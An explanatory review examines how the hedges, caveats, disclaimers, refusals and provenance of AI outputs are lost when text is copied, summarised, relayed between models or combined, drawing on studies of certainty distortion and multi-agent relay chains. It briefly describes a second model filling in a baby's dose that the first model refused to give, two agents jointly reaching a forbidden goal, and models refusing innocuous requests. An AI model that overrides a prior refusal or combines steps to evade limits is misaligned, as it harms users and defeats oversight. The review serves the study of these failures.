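# Do the safety properties of AI outputs survive copying, summarising, relaying and recombination?

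## What are the safety properties of an AI output, and what holds them in place?

A safety property of an AI output is a feature of the output, or of the system around it, that lowers the chance of harm. Examples include a phrase admitting doubt, a link to a source, a label marking a picture as machine-made and a refusal to answer. People and programs constantly move outputs out of their original setting. Someone may paste an answer into an email, a newsletter may print one sentence of it, or a second AI system may summarise it for a third. Whether a safety property survives depends on where it was originally and how the move changed the output.

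A large language model is a program that developers train on large amounts of text so that it can write, translate and summarise. Few people use a model on its own. They use an AI system, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines as one or more models together with other components, such as a chat interface. An agent is a language model that takes actions through software tools over many steps, such as creating files, filling in web forms or giving jobs to other agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this ability to act as the important difference between agents and earlier generative models. A lost caveat matters more with agents, because an agent may act on the unqualified claim where a person might have stopped to check.

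A pipeline is a series of models or agents in which each works on the output of the one before. A handoff is the message or stored note that one passes to the next. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) points out that agents often write to one another in free-form language instead of a rigid format. A free-form handoff has no required field for warnings, so a warning is passed on only if the sending model includes it.

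A model's context window is all the text it can refer to while generating a response, including the response itself. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page of developer documentation, compares it to working memory. The model has no other information except what it absorbed in training. When a long task fills the window, some systems use compaction, which replaces the earlier history with a shorter version, usually a summary. Anthropic says its interface removes the model's written-out reasoning from earlier turns even before the window fills, so a doubt that appeared only in the reasoning is gone by the user's next question.

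A monitor is a model or program that approves or blocks requests, answers or actions. It covers only the system in which its operator installed it. An artifact is anything that system produces, such as an answer, a summary, an image, code or a message to another agent. The artifact's deployment context is the system that produced it, together with that system's instructions, filters, monitoring and user.

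### Where a safety property sits

Many safety properties of an AI output are words in its text. A hedge, such as "may" or "suggests", marks a claim as uncertain. A caveat states a limit on when a claim or piece of advice holds. A disclaimer describes the speaker's standing ("I am not a doctor"), and a citation tells the reader where a claim came from. Nothing holds these words in place except the surrounding text. Any editor can drop them, and the remaining text usually reads well, sometimes better than before. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call one such change "uncertainty laundering", in which a weakly supported output loses its original uncertainty as it becomes a polished artifact.

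Other properties travel with the file. Metadata is information stored beside the content, such as a note inside an image file that records its date and the program that made it. A program that writes a fresh file can leave out the metadata without changing any pixels. Mondaq's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a legal briefing on draft European labelling rules, lists copying, reformatting and re-uploading as moments when metadata can be lost. A watermark is a pattern, visible or not, embedded in the content itself, so it is copied with the pixels and only a change to the content can damage it.

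A refusal applies to the exchange between the user and the system. It protects by withholding content, which leaves no text to copy or file to tag. Someone can copy the sentence "I can't help with that", but doing so doesn't stop anyone from asking another model the same question.

The remaining protections are outside the output itself. Bengio and colleagues describe filters on what goes into a model and what comes out, monitors that look for signs of malicious use, steps where a person must approve an action before it goes ahead, and sandboxes, which keep an agent from directly affecting the outside world. Some monitors read the model's written reasoning. A copied answer doesn't include that reasoning, so nobody who receives the copy can repeat the check. The copy also lacks the account history. In *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, Arvind Narayanan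 and Sayash Kapoor observe that an analyst reviewing an account with hundreds of queries has far more evidence than a check of any one query provides.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly that most safety questions can't be answered without specifying the context. Their main example is the phishing email, a message that tricks its reader into opening a harmful page or attachment. The text may be an ordinary note about an urgent deadline, with all the malicious content in the linked page. The model writing the email has no access to that page, so it could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. They allow a few exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful in any context. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to applying the claim so generally, arguing that some interventions make sense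 inside the model and others in the system or the deployment context.

The two sides seem closer than their titles suggest. If training leads a model to write "may" when the evidence is thin, the artifact is better, and that improvement can remain when the artifact is passed on. But training can't give the model knowledge of who will read the artifact next. Under *AgentStripes* (2026), a maturity checklist for agents, developers should check that content is safe for its destination before it leaves the agent's control. That is sensible advice for code about to run or a message about to be sent, but the check can't cover an inbox the answer may reach a year later.

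### How an artifact leaves its context

Five operations take an artifact out of the context in which a system made it:

- Copying reproduces it exactly in another place.
- Excerpting keeps a part and drops the rest.
- Rewriting puts the content into new words; summarising is rewriting at a shorter length.
- Relaying hands it to another model or person, who passes on a version of it.
- Combining merges it with other artifacts into one text or one plan.

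These operations overlap, since a relay usually involves a rewrite. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), a web standard for recording provenance (where a thing came from and what people or programs did to it), uses the general term "derivation" for transforming one entity into another, updating it or building a new one from it. The standard also lets a thing in a new place count as a new entity. Its example is a car that someone drives from Boston to Cambridge, which the standard allows a record to treat as two entities, one for each city. Similarly, an answer pasted from a chat window into an email may count as a new entity.

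Call the artifact x, the operation T and the property P. T preserves P if T(x) has P whenever x has P. A single counterexample shows that T does not preserve P. The definition only applies to artifacts that already have P, so adding disclaimers to texts that had none does not violate it. If two operations each preserve P, applying one after the other also preserves P.

Language models complicate this, because the same input can produce different outputs. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, therefore treat a model as a random operator:

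s(t+1) ~ T( s(t) | C )

Here s(t) is the text at step t, C is a fixed instruction, and ~ means that the next text is drawn at random from the model's possible outputs. A relay chain applies this operator repeatedly, and each model receives only the previous text and the instruction. In their set-up the instruction is to share the important parts with the next agent, so whether a caveat is kept depends on whether the model treats it as important. Because T is random, strict preservation is a demanding standard, and the practical question is how often P survives among the texts that had it.

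Exact copying exposes a gap in the definition. If T(x) = x, every property of x survives, but the filter, the approval step and the account history are lost. These belong to the pair (x, c), where c is the deployment context, rather than to x alone. Copying turns (x, c) into (x, d), where d is a new context, so it preserves the properties of the wording but does not guarantee those that c supplied.

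Combining takes at least two inputs, so we can write it as f(x, y). Whether the result has P when x and y both do depends on P. If every claim in x and y has a source, so does every claim in the text made by joining them end to end. But harmlessness is not always preserved. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents can sometimes reach a forbidden goal together even when neither can reach it alone.

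### One answer about ibuprofen

An invented case shows the operations at work. A woman tells a pharmacy's chat assistant that she is thirty, healthy and taking no other medicines. She asks whether ibuprofen would help her sore back, and how much of it she could give her baby. The assistant answers:

> Ibuprofen, at the dose on the pack, may ease your back pain. Do not take it if you have ever had a stomach ulcer. This is from the leaflet in the pack. I am not a doctor. I can't suggest a dose for your baby, so please ask a pharmacist.

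The answer has a hedge ("may"), a caveat about ulcers, a source, a disclaimer and a refusal. The pharmacy's filter has passed it, and a label on the screen marks it as AI-generated.

| Operation | What the recipient reads | What has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy, sent to her brother | All five sentences | The AI label, the filter, the details she gave |
| One-sentence excerpt, in a newsletter | "Ibuprofen, at the dose on the pack, may ease your back pain." | All of that, plus the caveat, source, disclaimer and refusal |
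| Summary, in a colleague's notes | "Ibuprofen relieves back pain but is unsuitable for people who have had an ulcer, according to its leaflet." | The context, the hedge, the dose limit, the disclaimer and the refusal |
| Handoff to a second model | "Back pain: ibuprofen, pack dose. Avoid if ulcers. Baby's dose: missing." | The context, the hedge, the source, the disclaimer and the fact that the first model declined |

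The exact copy may be the worst of the four for the brother, even though it looks the safest. If he takes a blood thinner, ibuprofen raises his risk of bleeding, but the assistant had no reason to mention this to a woman who took no other medicines. The answer was safe for her partly because of something she had typed earlier, which does not appear in the text.

In the newsletter, the editor kept "may" because it was part of the sentence they wanted, but cut the caveat, which was a separate sentence. If the assistant had written "Unless you have ever had a stomach ulcer, ibuprofen may ease your back pain", the same cut would have kept the caveat.

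The summary still cites the leaflet but changes the claim it is cited for from "may ease" to "relieves". Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "legitimacy laundering" for this kind of borrowed authority, where a document lends weight to a conclusion that its text does not justify.

In the handoff, the second model receives a blank where the first one refused. The word "missing" could describe an oversight or a decision, so a model instructed to complete the family's care plan may fill the blank in. The second model also cannot tell whether the ibuprofen advice came from a leaflet, the user's own preference or the first model's guess. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, calls this provenance loss. It can lead to what the survey calls safety attribute laundering, in which the transformed text appears to have a stronger role than its origin warrants. Checking the wording later cannot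 recover provenance that was lost at an earlier step.

As an example of combination, suppose the woman catches a cold the next day and asks a different assistant about it. It recommends a cold remedy, again at the dose on the pack, and the remedy contains ibuprofen. Following either answer alone keeps her within the daily limit, but following both may take her past it, even though neither answer was changed.

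### Accidents, deliberate removal and harmless losses

Nobody in these cases set out to remove a warning. Deliberate removal is a different problem, because a designer can list ordinary operations in advance and test against them, while someone who wants a warning gone can keep trying until something works. The European Union's Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, which the European Commission published in June 2026, distinguishes the two. According to Lewis Silkin's *The EU's new AI labelling rules* (2026), markings must withstand common processing, such as compression, cropping, format conversion and print-and-scan, and also adversarial attacks, such as removing a marking or copying it. Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) adds that providers must prohibit tampering in their acceptable use policies. That might deter deliberate removal, but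 it doesn't stop a website from stripping metadata from every upload.

The same edit can be accidental or deliberate. A newsletter might lose the ulcer warning by accident when it cuts the ibuprofen answer to one sentence, and an advertiser might make the same cut to get rid of the warning. Deliberate misuse may not involve removing anything. Narayanan and Kapoor describe an adversary who has a model summarise news stories accurately and adds the misleading context separately.

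Losing a safety property doesn't always do harm. A pharmacist who reads a summary without the ulcer warning already knows about the risk. If a doctor checks the answer and sends it out under her own name, she should delete "I am not a doctor" because it is no longer true. Other warnings are wrong from the start. If the assistant had added that nobody should take ibuprofen with food, a summary would be better without that line. Refusals can be mistaken too, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect a model that lacks the context to refuse innocuous requests. Bengio and colleagues note that people can forge watermarks and metadata. A forged label does more damage if it survives copying.

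A count of lost caveats therefore measures change. To tell whether losing a caveat did harm, we also need to know whether it was true and whether the person or program receiving the output still needed it. The count can also miss harm. The warning that the brother needed was never in the answer, so counting what was lost would not detect its absence.

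## Do hedges, caveats and disclaimers survive a single summary or rewrite?

A rewrite can only remove a warning that the original answer contained, and explicit medical disclaimers have become rare. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions, three times each, to language models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted only statements that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice. The share of answers with such a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. The 2022 figure is shaky because it comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which gave disclaimers in 80.7% of its mental health answers but only 0.3% of its answers about drug safety and interactions.

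An audit from November 2026 seems to show the opposite. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) gave 41 models 19 mental health cases, each worded as a clinician, a caregiver or the patient might put it. Of the 35,055 responses, 85% advised seeing a professional and 11% disclaimed medical competence.

The 85% and 0.97% figures cover different kinds of sentence. Sharma and colleagues did not count phrases like "consult your physician" because those phrases don't describe the model's own limits. The 0.97% is more comparable with the 11%, and the gap between them probably comes from the choice of questions and models. Flathers and colleagues asked only about mental health, and a few models raise their average. Qwen 3.5 Plus disclaimed competence in 91% of its responses, while 21 of the 41 models did so in fewer than 2%. GPT-3.5 Turbo appears in both studies, and in the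 audit it gave a disclaimer in only 12% of its responses to patients. So the 11% is weak evidence that disclaimers have come back.

Whether a response advises seeing a professional also depends on who is asking. The advice appeared in 95% of responses to patients and caregivers but 66% of responses to clinicians. A clinician who forwards an answer to a patient may therefore pass on text that never contained the advice. The 85% figure may be somewhat high, since it comes from an AI judge. In a sample where the judge found the advice in 85% of responses, human coders found it in 74%.

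### How certain a text sounds after one rewrite

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured what happens to hedges when a model only has to reword a text. They use the term certainty distortion for a change in how certain a text sounds after a rewrite that should have kept its meaning. Let c(x) be the certainty that text x expresses, from 0 to 1. For an original x_o and a model's version x_M, the difference is

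δ = c(x_M) − c(x_o)

Certainty distortion over a set of texts is the share of pairs in which δ is not zero. It is the sum of an upward part (the share with δ > 0) and a downward part (the share with δ < 0). Changing "X may cause Y" to "X causes Y" counts as upward even if X does cause Y, because certainty distortion measures faithfulness to the source, not truth.

c(x) can't be measured directly, so the researchers had GPT-5.4 mini compare the two texts. It saw them as Text A and Text B, with no sign of which was the original, and chose from a five-point scale from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B". It judged every pair twice, once in each order, and the researchers counted a pair as a tie if the model favoured a different text each time.

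To check the judge, 129 people rated 240 of the pairs. They agreed poorly with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The judge matched the average human verdict better than a typical individual did (a correlation of 0.47 against 0.34), although the raters' disagreement makes that average an uncertain standard. Separately, an early version of the judge rated one text as more certain in 13 of 100 pairs that the researchers had built to sound equally certain. Some of the measured distortion is probably noise of this kind.

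Models paraphrased 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them chosen because they contained hedges. The models also rewrote the findings as if for The New York Times and simplified the X-ray sentences for patients.

| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, as news | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, for patients | Upward ÷ downward, science | Upward ÷ downward, X-ray |
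|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The first four columns of figures give total certainty distortion. In the last two, a number above 1 means the model strengthened claims more often than it weakened them. Most models did, though Llama 3.3 did the opposite for X-ray findings. In one typical case of strengthening, a paper reported that specialty culture and peer influence "appears to be" a significant factor in antibiotic decisions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that they heavily influence those decisions.

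These totals include sentences that had no hedge to lose, so the quarter of scientific findings that sounded least certain is a better test of whether hedges survive. Every model except GPT-5.4 nano made 50 to 75% of these findings sound more certain. The models did the same to 25 to 30% of the least certain X-ray sentences.

However, most of the shifts are small. Counting only the pairs that the judge called clearly different lowers distortion in the news task from 44–75% to 4.3–15.6%. Four of the five models still lean upward by this count, with ratios of 1.4 to 1.8. An older automatic classifier, which scores each text separately, gave 29–42% for the same news rewrites. The upward lean of most models therefore seems more reliable than any particular percentage.

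The models in the table are mostly small, so Belem and colleagues also ran larger ones between March and May 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 distorted 55.7% of the news rewrites, compared with Haiku's 74.8%, but barely differed from Haiku on X-ray paraphrases. GPT-5.4 distorted 46.1% of the news rewrites. It strengthened the claim in only 15.1% and weakened it in about 31%, which could lead a reader to ignore a well-supported finding.

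Rates were lower for whole documents. When models rewrote or summarised 500 abstracts, they changed the certainty of 15 to 25% of the matched claims, and made claims more certain 3 to 11 times as often as less certain. In complete X-ray findings the rate was only 2 to 5% of sentences, though most sentences in these reports are firm descriptions with little uncertainty to lose. The researchers treat the document results as preliminary because they have not checked the version of the judge used for documents against human ratings.

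They also had each model paraphrase its own output up to five times. For scientific findings, nearly all the change came in the first rewrite. In X-ray sentences, shifts toward certainty kept accumulating. Claude Haiku 4.5 had strengthened 20% of these sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. In one case, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and later "are present", although no single step looks like a serious error.

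### Uncertain diagnoses in clinical notes

In a clinical note, "possible pneumonia" may call for another scan, while "pneumonia" may lead straight to treatment. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, built a benchmark from 1,200 clinical documents to test whether models keep this distinction. Each of its 9,184 pairs contains a medical condition and the phrase that gives its status, such as "possible" or "cannot exclude". They sorted the phrases into five levels, from certainly absent to under investigation.

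Three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b, then summarised each document for another clinician or rewrote it in plain language for the patient. For every pair, the researchers checked whether the condition appeared in the output. Among the conditions that appeared, they measured how often the model kept the same level of certainty, stated the condition as definite, made it more certain but not definite, or added uncertainty. The table gives the range across the three models. The "guarded" prompt told the model to preserve uncertain statements and add no diagnoses of its own.

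| Task and prompt | Condition kept | Of those, same level | Of those, stated as definite | Condition and level both kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary, plain | 50–55% | 43–46% | 38–42% | 23–24% |
| Summary, guarded | 59–68% | 56–63% | 24–29% | 33–42% |
| Patient version, plain | 33–48% | 34–39% | 43–45% | 11–18% |
| Patient version, guarded | 37–51% | 43–48% | 34–40% | 16–24% |

The last column multiplies the first two. It overstates the harm, because a summary should leave some conditions out. But when a model did mention a condition under the plain prompt, it kept the original level of certainty less than half the time. Only 4 to 6% of the retained conditions shifted partly towards certainty and about 1 to 2% became less certain, so the usual error was to drop the qualifying phrase altogether.

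These losses are much larger than the 2 to 5% that Belem and colleagues found in complete X-ray findings, but they counted every sentence, including the many firm ones, while the benchmark covers only conditions that come with a status phrase. About 35% of the benchmark's pairs are firm denials such as "no evidence of", which are not hedges. Two reviewers with medical backgrounds also checked 891 automatically extracted pairs and judged 82% correct. The benchmark's exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the gap between definite statements and added doubt, which is too wide for labelling errors to explain easily.

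### Caveats about who and when

A claim can keep its hedge and still lose a caveat. "The drug may help children" is tentative, but it covers far more children than a trial of 150 teenagers did. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for this kind of broadening in 4,900 summaries by ten models. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it did any of the following:

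- It dropped the quantity or group and spoke of a whole category, as in "parental warmth is protective".
- It put a past result into the present tense.
- It turned a finding into a recommendation.

In one example, the original paper found that the drug dulaglutide, at two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary called it "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary left out the period, the doses and the comparison with a placebo. Peters and Chin-Yee note that many of the broadened claims still contained words like "may" and "suggests", so checking only for hedges would not have caught them.

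Across all models, the odds of a generalised conclusion were about twice as high in the summaries as in the original abstracts. LLaMA 3.3 70B and ChatGPT-4o were among the worst, while the three Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. These scores are dated, as the newest models in the study are from early 2025. The ranking may not hold for newer models or other measures. In the 2026 study of certainty, Claude Haiku 4.5 was close to the worst of the five small models at rewriting findings as news.

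### Settings and instructions

The two studies disagree about whether lowering a model's temperature helps. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is, and at zero the model nearly always picks the most likely next word. Peters and Chin-Yee found the odds of a generalised conclusion 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7, and they recommend the lower setting. Belem and colleagues found that certainty distortion rose by 9 to 20% at temperature 0, mostly because claims became stronger. The studies used different models and measured different kinds of loss, so both results may be right. Lowering the temperature to protect caveats could therefore weaken hedges.

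Instructions help more when they specify what to keep. When Peters and Chin-Yee told models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly double those with a simple request for a summary (odds ratio 1.90, 95% interval 1.11 to 3.26), although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. In the 2026 tests, telling models to preserve the meaning and not to hallucinate reduced certainty distortion somewhat, but the shifts still tended towards greater certainty. Only an explicit request to preserve the degree of certainty roughly balanced upward and downward shifts.

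Even if errors balance out across many rewrites, a single rewrite can still mislead its reader. With all three instructions in place, distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for scientific paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news, so about two rewrites in five still had the wrong degree of certainty. The guarded prompt in the clinical benchmark also helped only partly, raising the share of retained conditions at the right level by 7 to 19 percentage points, to 62.5% at best. Such instructions are easy to add and worth using, but someone still has to compare the rewrite with its source.

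### How people compare

People lose hedges and caveats too. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared 462 press releases from 20 British universities with the research papers behind them and 668 resulting news stories. *Causal interpretation of correlational studies*, a later analysis of German medical news, gives their main figures. About 40% of the press releases offered advice that the paper did not support, and a third presented a correlation as a cause. Of the news stories, 36% offered unsupported advice and 39% presented a correlation as a cause. Much of the exaggeration was therefore already in the press releases. The rates were lower for press releases from journals, at 23% and 21%.

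Exaggeration did not bring the universities significantly more coverage. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) later tested the common belief that caveats put journalists off, and found no evidence for it. Press releases may have improved after the first study. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that causal overstatement fell from 28% of the relevant press releases in 2014 to 13% in 2015, but the uncertainty ranges overlap and the fall could be due to chance.

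Researchers also drop qualifications in their own papers. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that 52.5% of abstracts evaluating AI models make a claim about "AI" in general from a result about particular models. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that papers stated their main results more strongly in their conclusions than in their discussion sections, though its evidence comes from one language model and a few journals. An AI model that can read only the abstract may start from a text that has already lost some of its hedges, and even a faithful summary would not restore them.

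Two comparisons suggest that models do worse than at least some people. The judge in *From 'May' to 'Is'* found certainty distortion in 23.9% of human-written news versions of the same scientific findings, and in 44 to 75% of the models' versions. Peters and Chin-Yee compared AI summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries of the same articles in NEJM Journal Watch, a digest by medical experts for other clinicians. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries as in the human ones, which did not differ significantly from the articles.

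Neither comparison is quite fair. The journalists may have had more information than the one sentence the models received, and Journal Watch authors set a high standard; a university press office might have done much worse. However, *Using Large Language Models to Summarize Evidence in Biomedical Articles*, an exploratory comparison, found that AI and human summaries had similar numbers of errors, and that the AI summaries more often included an assessment of the quality of the research.

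### Why hedges disappear

Pressure for brevity explains part of the loss of hedges, since they take up words. Belem and colleagues found that shorter outputs were more likely to sound too certain. But in the news task, several models still strengthened the claim in about half of the rewrites that were within one word of the original length. A looser word limit would therefore probably not fix the problem.

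Journalistic style explains some of the rest. Where a paper said that studies "provide evidence" for a way of regrowing tissue after amputation, several models wrote that scientists or researchers "have discovered" it. Models still raised certainty more often in the news task than in the others after the researchers allowed for length and similarity of meaning. But style can't explain all of it, because models also strengthened claims in plain paraphrases, and in the news task they distorted certainty more often than the journalists did.

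The researchers found almost no relationship between the shifts and how far the models said they agreed with each scientific finding. This suggests that models don't strengthen claims because they already believe them.

Training on human preferences is a plausible cause of these losses, but none of these studies tested it. Developers adjust models using human ratings of their answers, and raters may prefer answers that sound confident. Belem and colleagues cite earlier work on question answering in which raters penalised expressions of uncertainty, and models favoured stronger wording after this kind of training. Rewriting is a different task, so testing the idea there would require comparing the same model's rewrites before and after such training. *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests a related reason for lost caveats, which is that models may overuse sweeping statements because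 they rate them as more credible than they should.

Failure to recognise hedges seems a less likely cause. When Du and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Flash one status phrase at a time and asked for its level, it was right 78.4% of the time. It did worst on "possible", which it had trouble distinguishing from neighbouring levels. When rewriting or summarising under the plain prompt, the same model kept the correct level for only 39 to 46% of the conditions it retained. The researchers infer that models can often recognise the uncertainty but give it too little priority while writing.

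### Hedges that nobody needs

Some hedges carry little information. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reviews evidence that the hedges in models' own answers often don't match how certain the model is. If an assistant writes "may" in front of every claim, the reader loses very little when a summary drops the word. The same isn't true of the X-ray reports, where a radiologist chose "could represent" to describe a particular image.

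A summary can also remove verbal padding and keep the more deliberate hedges. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that shortening transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos mainly removed conversational hesitation. Formal expressions of uncertainty rose slightly or did not change significantly.

The strongest case for plainer text is that patients may not understand the original at all. *ReLay* (2026) cites a study in which medical writers took more than 165 minutes on average to write one plain-language summary, and AI assistance cut drafting time by over 40%. It also cites findings that AI summaries can match, and occasionally beat, human ones on readability and informativeness. Those measures don't include certainty, so a summary could score well on both after changing "possible" to "definite". In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated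 artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave mostly positive feedback on AI summaries of patients' records, even though one summary had changed a "moderate" narrowing of a heart valve to "severe".

Simplifying a sentence doesn't require removing its hedge, since "You might have pneumonia" is as simple as "You have pneumonia". Four of the five models in the certainty table distorted X-ray sentences less often when simplifying them for patients than when paraphrasing them. In the clinical benchmark, patient versions were worse than summaries for clinicians, but those patient versions covered whole documents and dropped much more of the content.

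Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, suggest judging a summary partly by whether the reader can recover what it left out. They want AI literature tools to report how much information a summary omits and how recoverable it is. That would help a reader who has both the summary and access to the source, but someone who receives only a sentence pasted from the summary would have neither the report nor the missing hedge.

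## Do the losses grow as text passes through many models?

Suppose each model in a chain keeps a hedge with probability r, and that a hedge never returns once a model has dropped it. The chance that it survives n steps is then

S(n) = r^n

If each model in a chain keeps 90% of the hedges it receives, about 35% remain after ten models and 12% after twenty. Half the hedges remain after ln 0.5 / ln r steps, where r is the fraction kept at each step. That is between six and seven steps when r is 0.9, and 69 steps when r is 0.99.

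In tests on real chains, losses tend to grow with the number of steps, but much of the damage usually comes early, and how much of the text remains at the end depends heavily on the model and its instructions. These results contradict the formula's assumptions that all parts of a text are equally fragile, that every step is equally risky and that nothing puts a lost part back.

### One news story through 100 steps

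Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote a 195-word news story about a city's plan to renovate three libraries and passed it through a chain of 100 steps. At each step, they instructed Gemini 3.0 Flash to share the important parts. They ran the chain 100 times and tracked 26 elements of the story.

On average, 8.8 of the 26 elements (34%) remained at the end. About two-thirds disappeared within the first 20 steps, and the count then stayed near nine. The text shrank to about 50 words, mostly because the model deleted details rather than replacing them with vaguer ones.

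| Type of element | Share left after 100 steps | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| Place name | 100% | Over 100 steps |
| Organisation, money, quantities | About 50% or more | Over 100 steps |
| People's names, dates, vote count | 25–50% | 7–57 steps |
| Percentages, quotes, durations | Under 25% | 1–3 steps |
| Claims, hedges | Under 25% | 1 step |

These categories are small. The only hedges were "likely to increase" and "acknowledged concerns", and the only place name was Riverside. The study's 100 runs give good evidence of what happens to those phrases, but much weaker evidence about hedges in general.

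Ghafouri and Ferrara infer that tentative claims reach the end of the chain without their qualifications. That may happen, but the claims they tracked had a half-life of one step, so some hedges probably disappeared because the whole sentence was dropped. In the story, "likely to increase" is part of a councillor's warning about the budget, and a reader who never sees that warning is no better off than one who sees an overconfident version of it.

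After step 100, the researchers asked the model to present the story to a human reader. The average number of elements barely changed, from 8.7 to 8.8. The model had no access to the original, so it had no source for the missing details.

### Why the curve flattens

No single value of r can produce this pattern. In the table below, the first row is data and the other rows are calculated from the formula.

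| | Elements left after 20 steps | Elements left after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | About 9 | 8.8 |
| All 26 with r = 0.9892 | 21 | 8.8 |
| All 26 with r = 0.948 | 9 | 0.1 |
| 9 with r = 1, and 17 with r = 0.8 | 9.2 | 9.0 |

A mixture of stable and fragile elements fits much better. The fragile ones disappear early, leaving a core that the model nearly always treats as important. Few hedges are left by the time the curve flattens, so the flat part doesn't mean that later steps are safe for them.

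The text also gets shorter along the way. A 50-word message gives the model less to cut than a 195-word story, so the same element may be more likely to survive step 50 than step 1. The average curve doesn't distinguish this effect from that of the mixture.

A fact can also be lost after surviving for a long time. In one test in *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026), a fact lasted through 30 sessions of a growing summary but gradually moved towards the end of the text. It disappeared within the next five sessions, when the summary exceeded its word limit and the software cut off the end.

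### Convergence on moderate confidence

A second experiment by Ghafouri and Ferrara measured how certain a text sounds. They wrote ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight, with wording that ranged from "remains speculative" to "biological certainty". Each went through 100 chains of 100 steps, and the researchers scored its assertiveness from 0 to 10. The scores started between 2.4 and 7.2, but by the end the averages for all ten texts were within 0.6 points of one another, at about 4.4. The hedged texts gained 0.5 to 1.8 points, and the assertive ones lost 1.3 to 2.6.

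Someone who reads only the final versions can hardly tell which texts began as speculation and which as firm claims. If the original wording reflected the strength of the evidence, the chain has erased that information. Toning down a claim is still an improvement when the original was absurdly certain.

All ten texts were about the same topic, so 4.4 may not be a general default. The model may have learned in training that the evidence on sweeteners is moderate and rewritten every version to match. Repeating the test with a well-established fact and a baseless claim would help show whether it did.

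The result seems to conflict with Belem and colleagues' finding that most models strengthen claims more often than they weaken them. The starting texts probably explain part of the difference, since several of the sweetener texts were far more assertive than ordinary scientific prose and so had more room to be weakened. Belem and colleagues also found that most models weakened 20 to 50% of the scientific findings that sounded most certain. But two models strengthened about a fifth of these findings, which would be unexpected if models moved claims toward a middle value.

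The task may matter too, because a model that shares only "the important parts" can drop an extreme sentence, whereas a paraphrase has to keep it in some form. The measures also differ. A few large falls can outweigh many small rises in an average score, but not in a count of rewrites. The choice of model looks like a weaker explanation, because Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a relative of the model in the chains, was among those that mostly strengthened scientific claims. Putting the same texts through both tasks and scoring them with both measures would separate these explanations.

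### Arguments and alarm

Warnings can also weaken without any hedging words being lost. Ghafouri and Ferrara relayed a balanced text on data privacy that gave three perspectives and explained that every approach involved trade-offs. After 100 steps, the texts contained an average of 0.91 perspectives, and only 59% still acknowledged a trade-off.

How much of an argument survived depended on what else was in the text. An environmental argument for denser housing kept 34% of its key terms when it was the only argument in the text, but 14% when the text contained three others. A caveat may also lose more of its content when it appears among more striking points, although the study did not test caveats directly.

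A change of instruction can do more damage than many repetitions of the same one. After an anxious post about a career move had gone through 100 steps, an AI judge still classified 96% of the versions as mainly anxious. The researchers then asked the model to share the post with a human reader, and the figure fell to 27%. Most of the new versions sounded hopeful. An estimate of r from one kind of step may therefore be a poor guide to r for another kind.

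### What human readers noticed

For each type of content, Ghafouri and Ferrara recruited about 200 people to read either the original texts or versions that had been relayed through 100 steps and then rewritten for humans. Readers of the original library story answered 81% of the factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for readers of the relayed version. The gap reflects what the relayed version left out more than what readers forgot. Only 1% of those who read it could identify the councillor who had voted against the plan, though 78% knew how much the city would spend.

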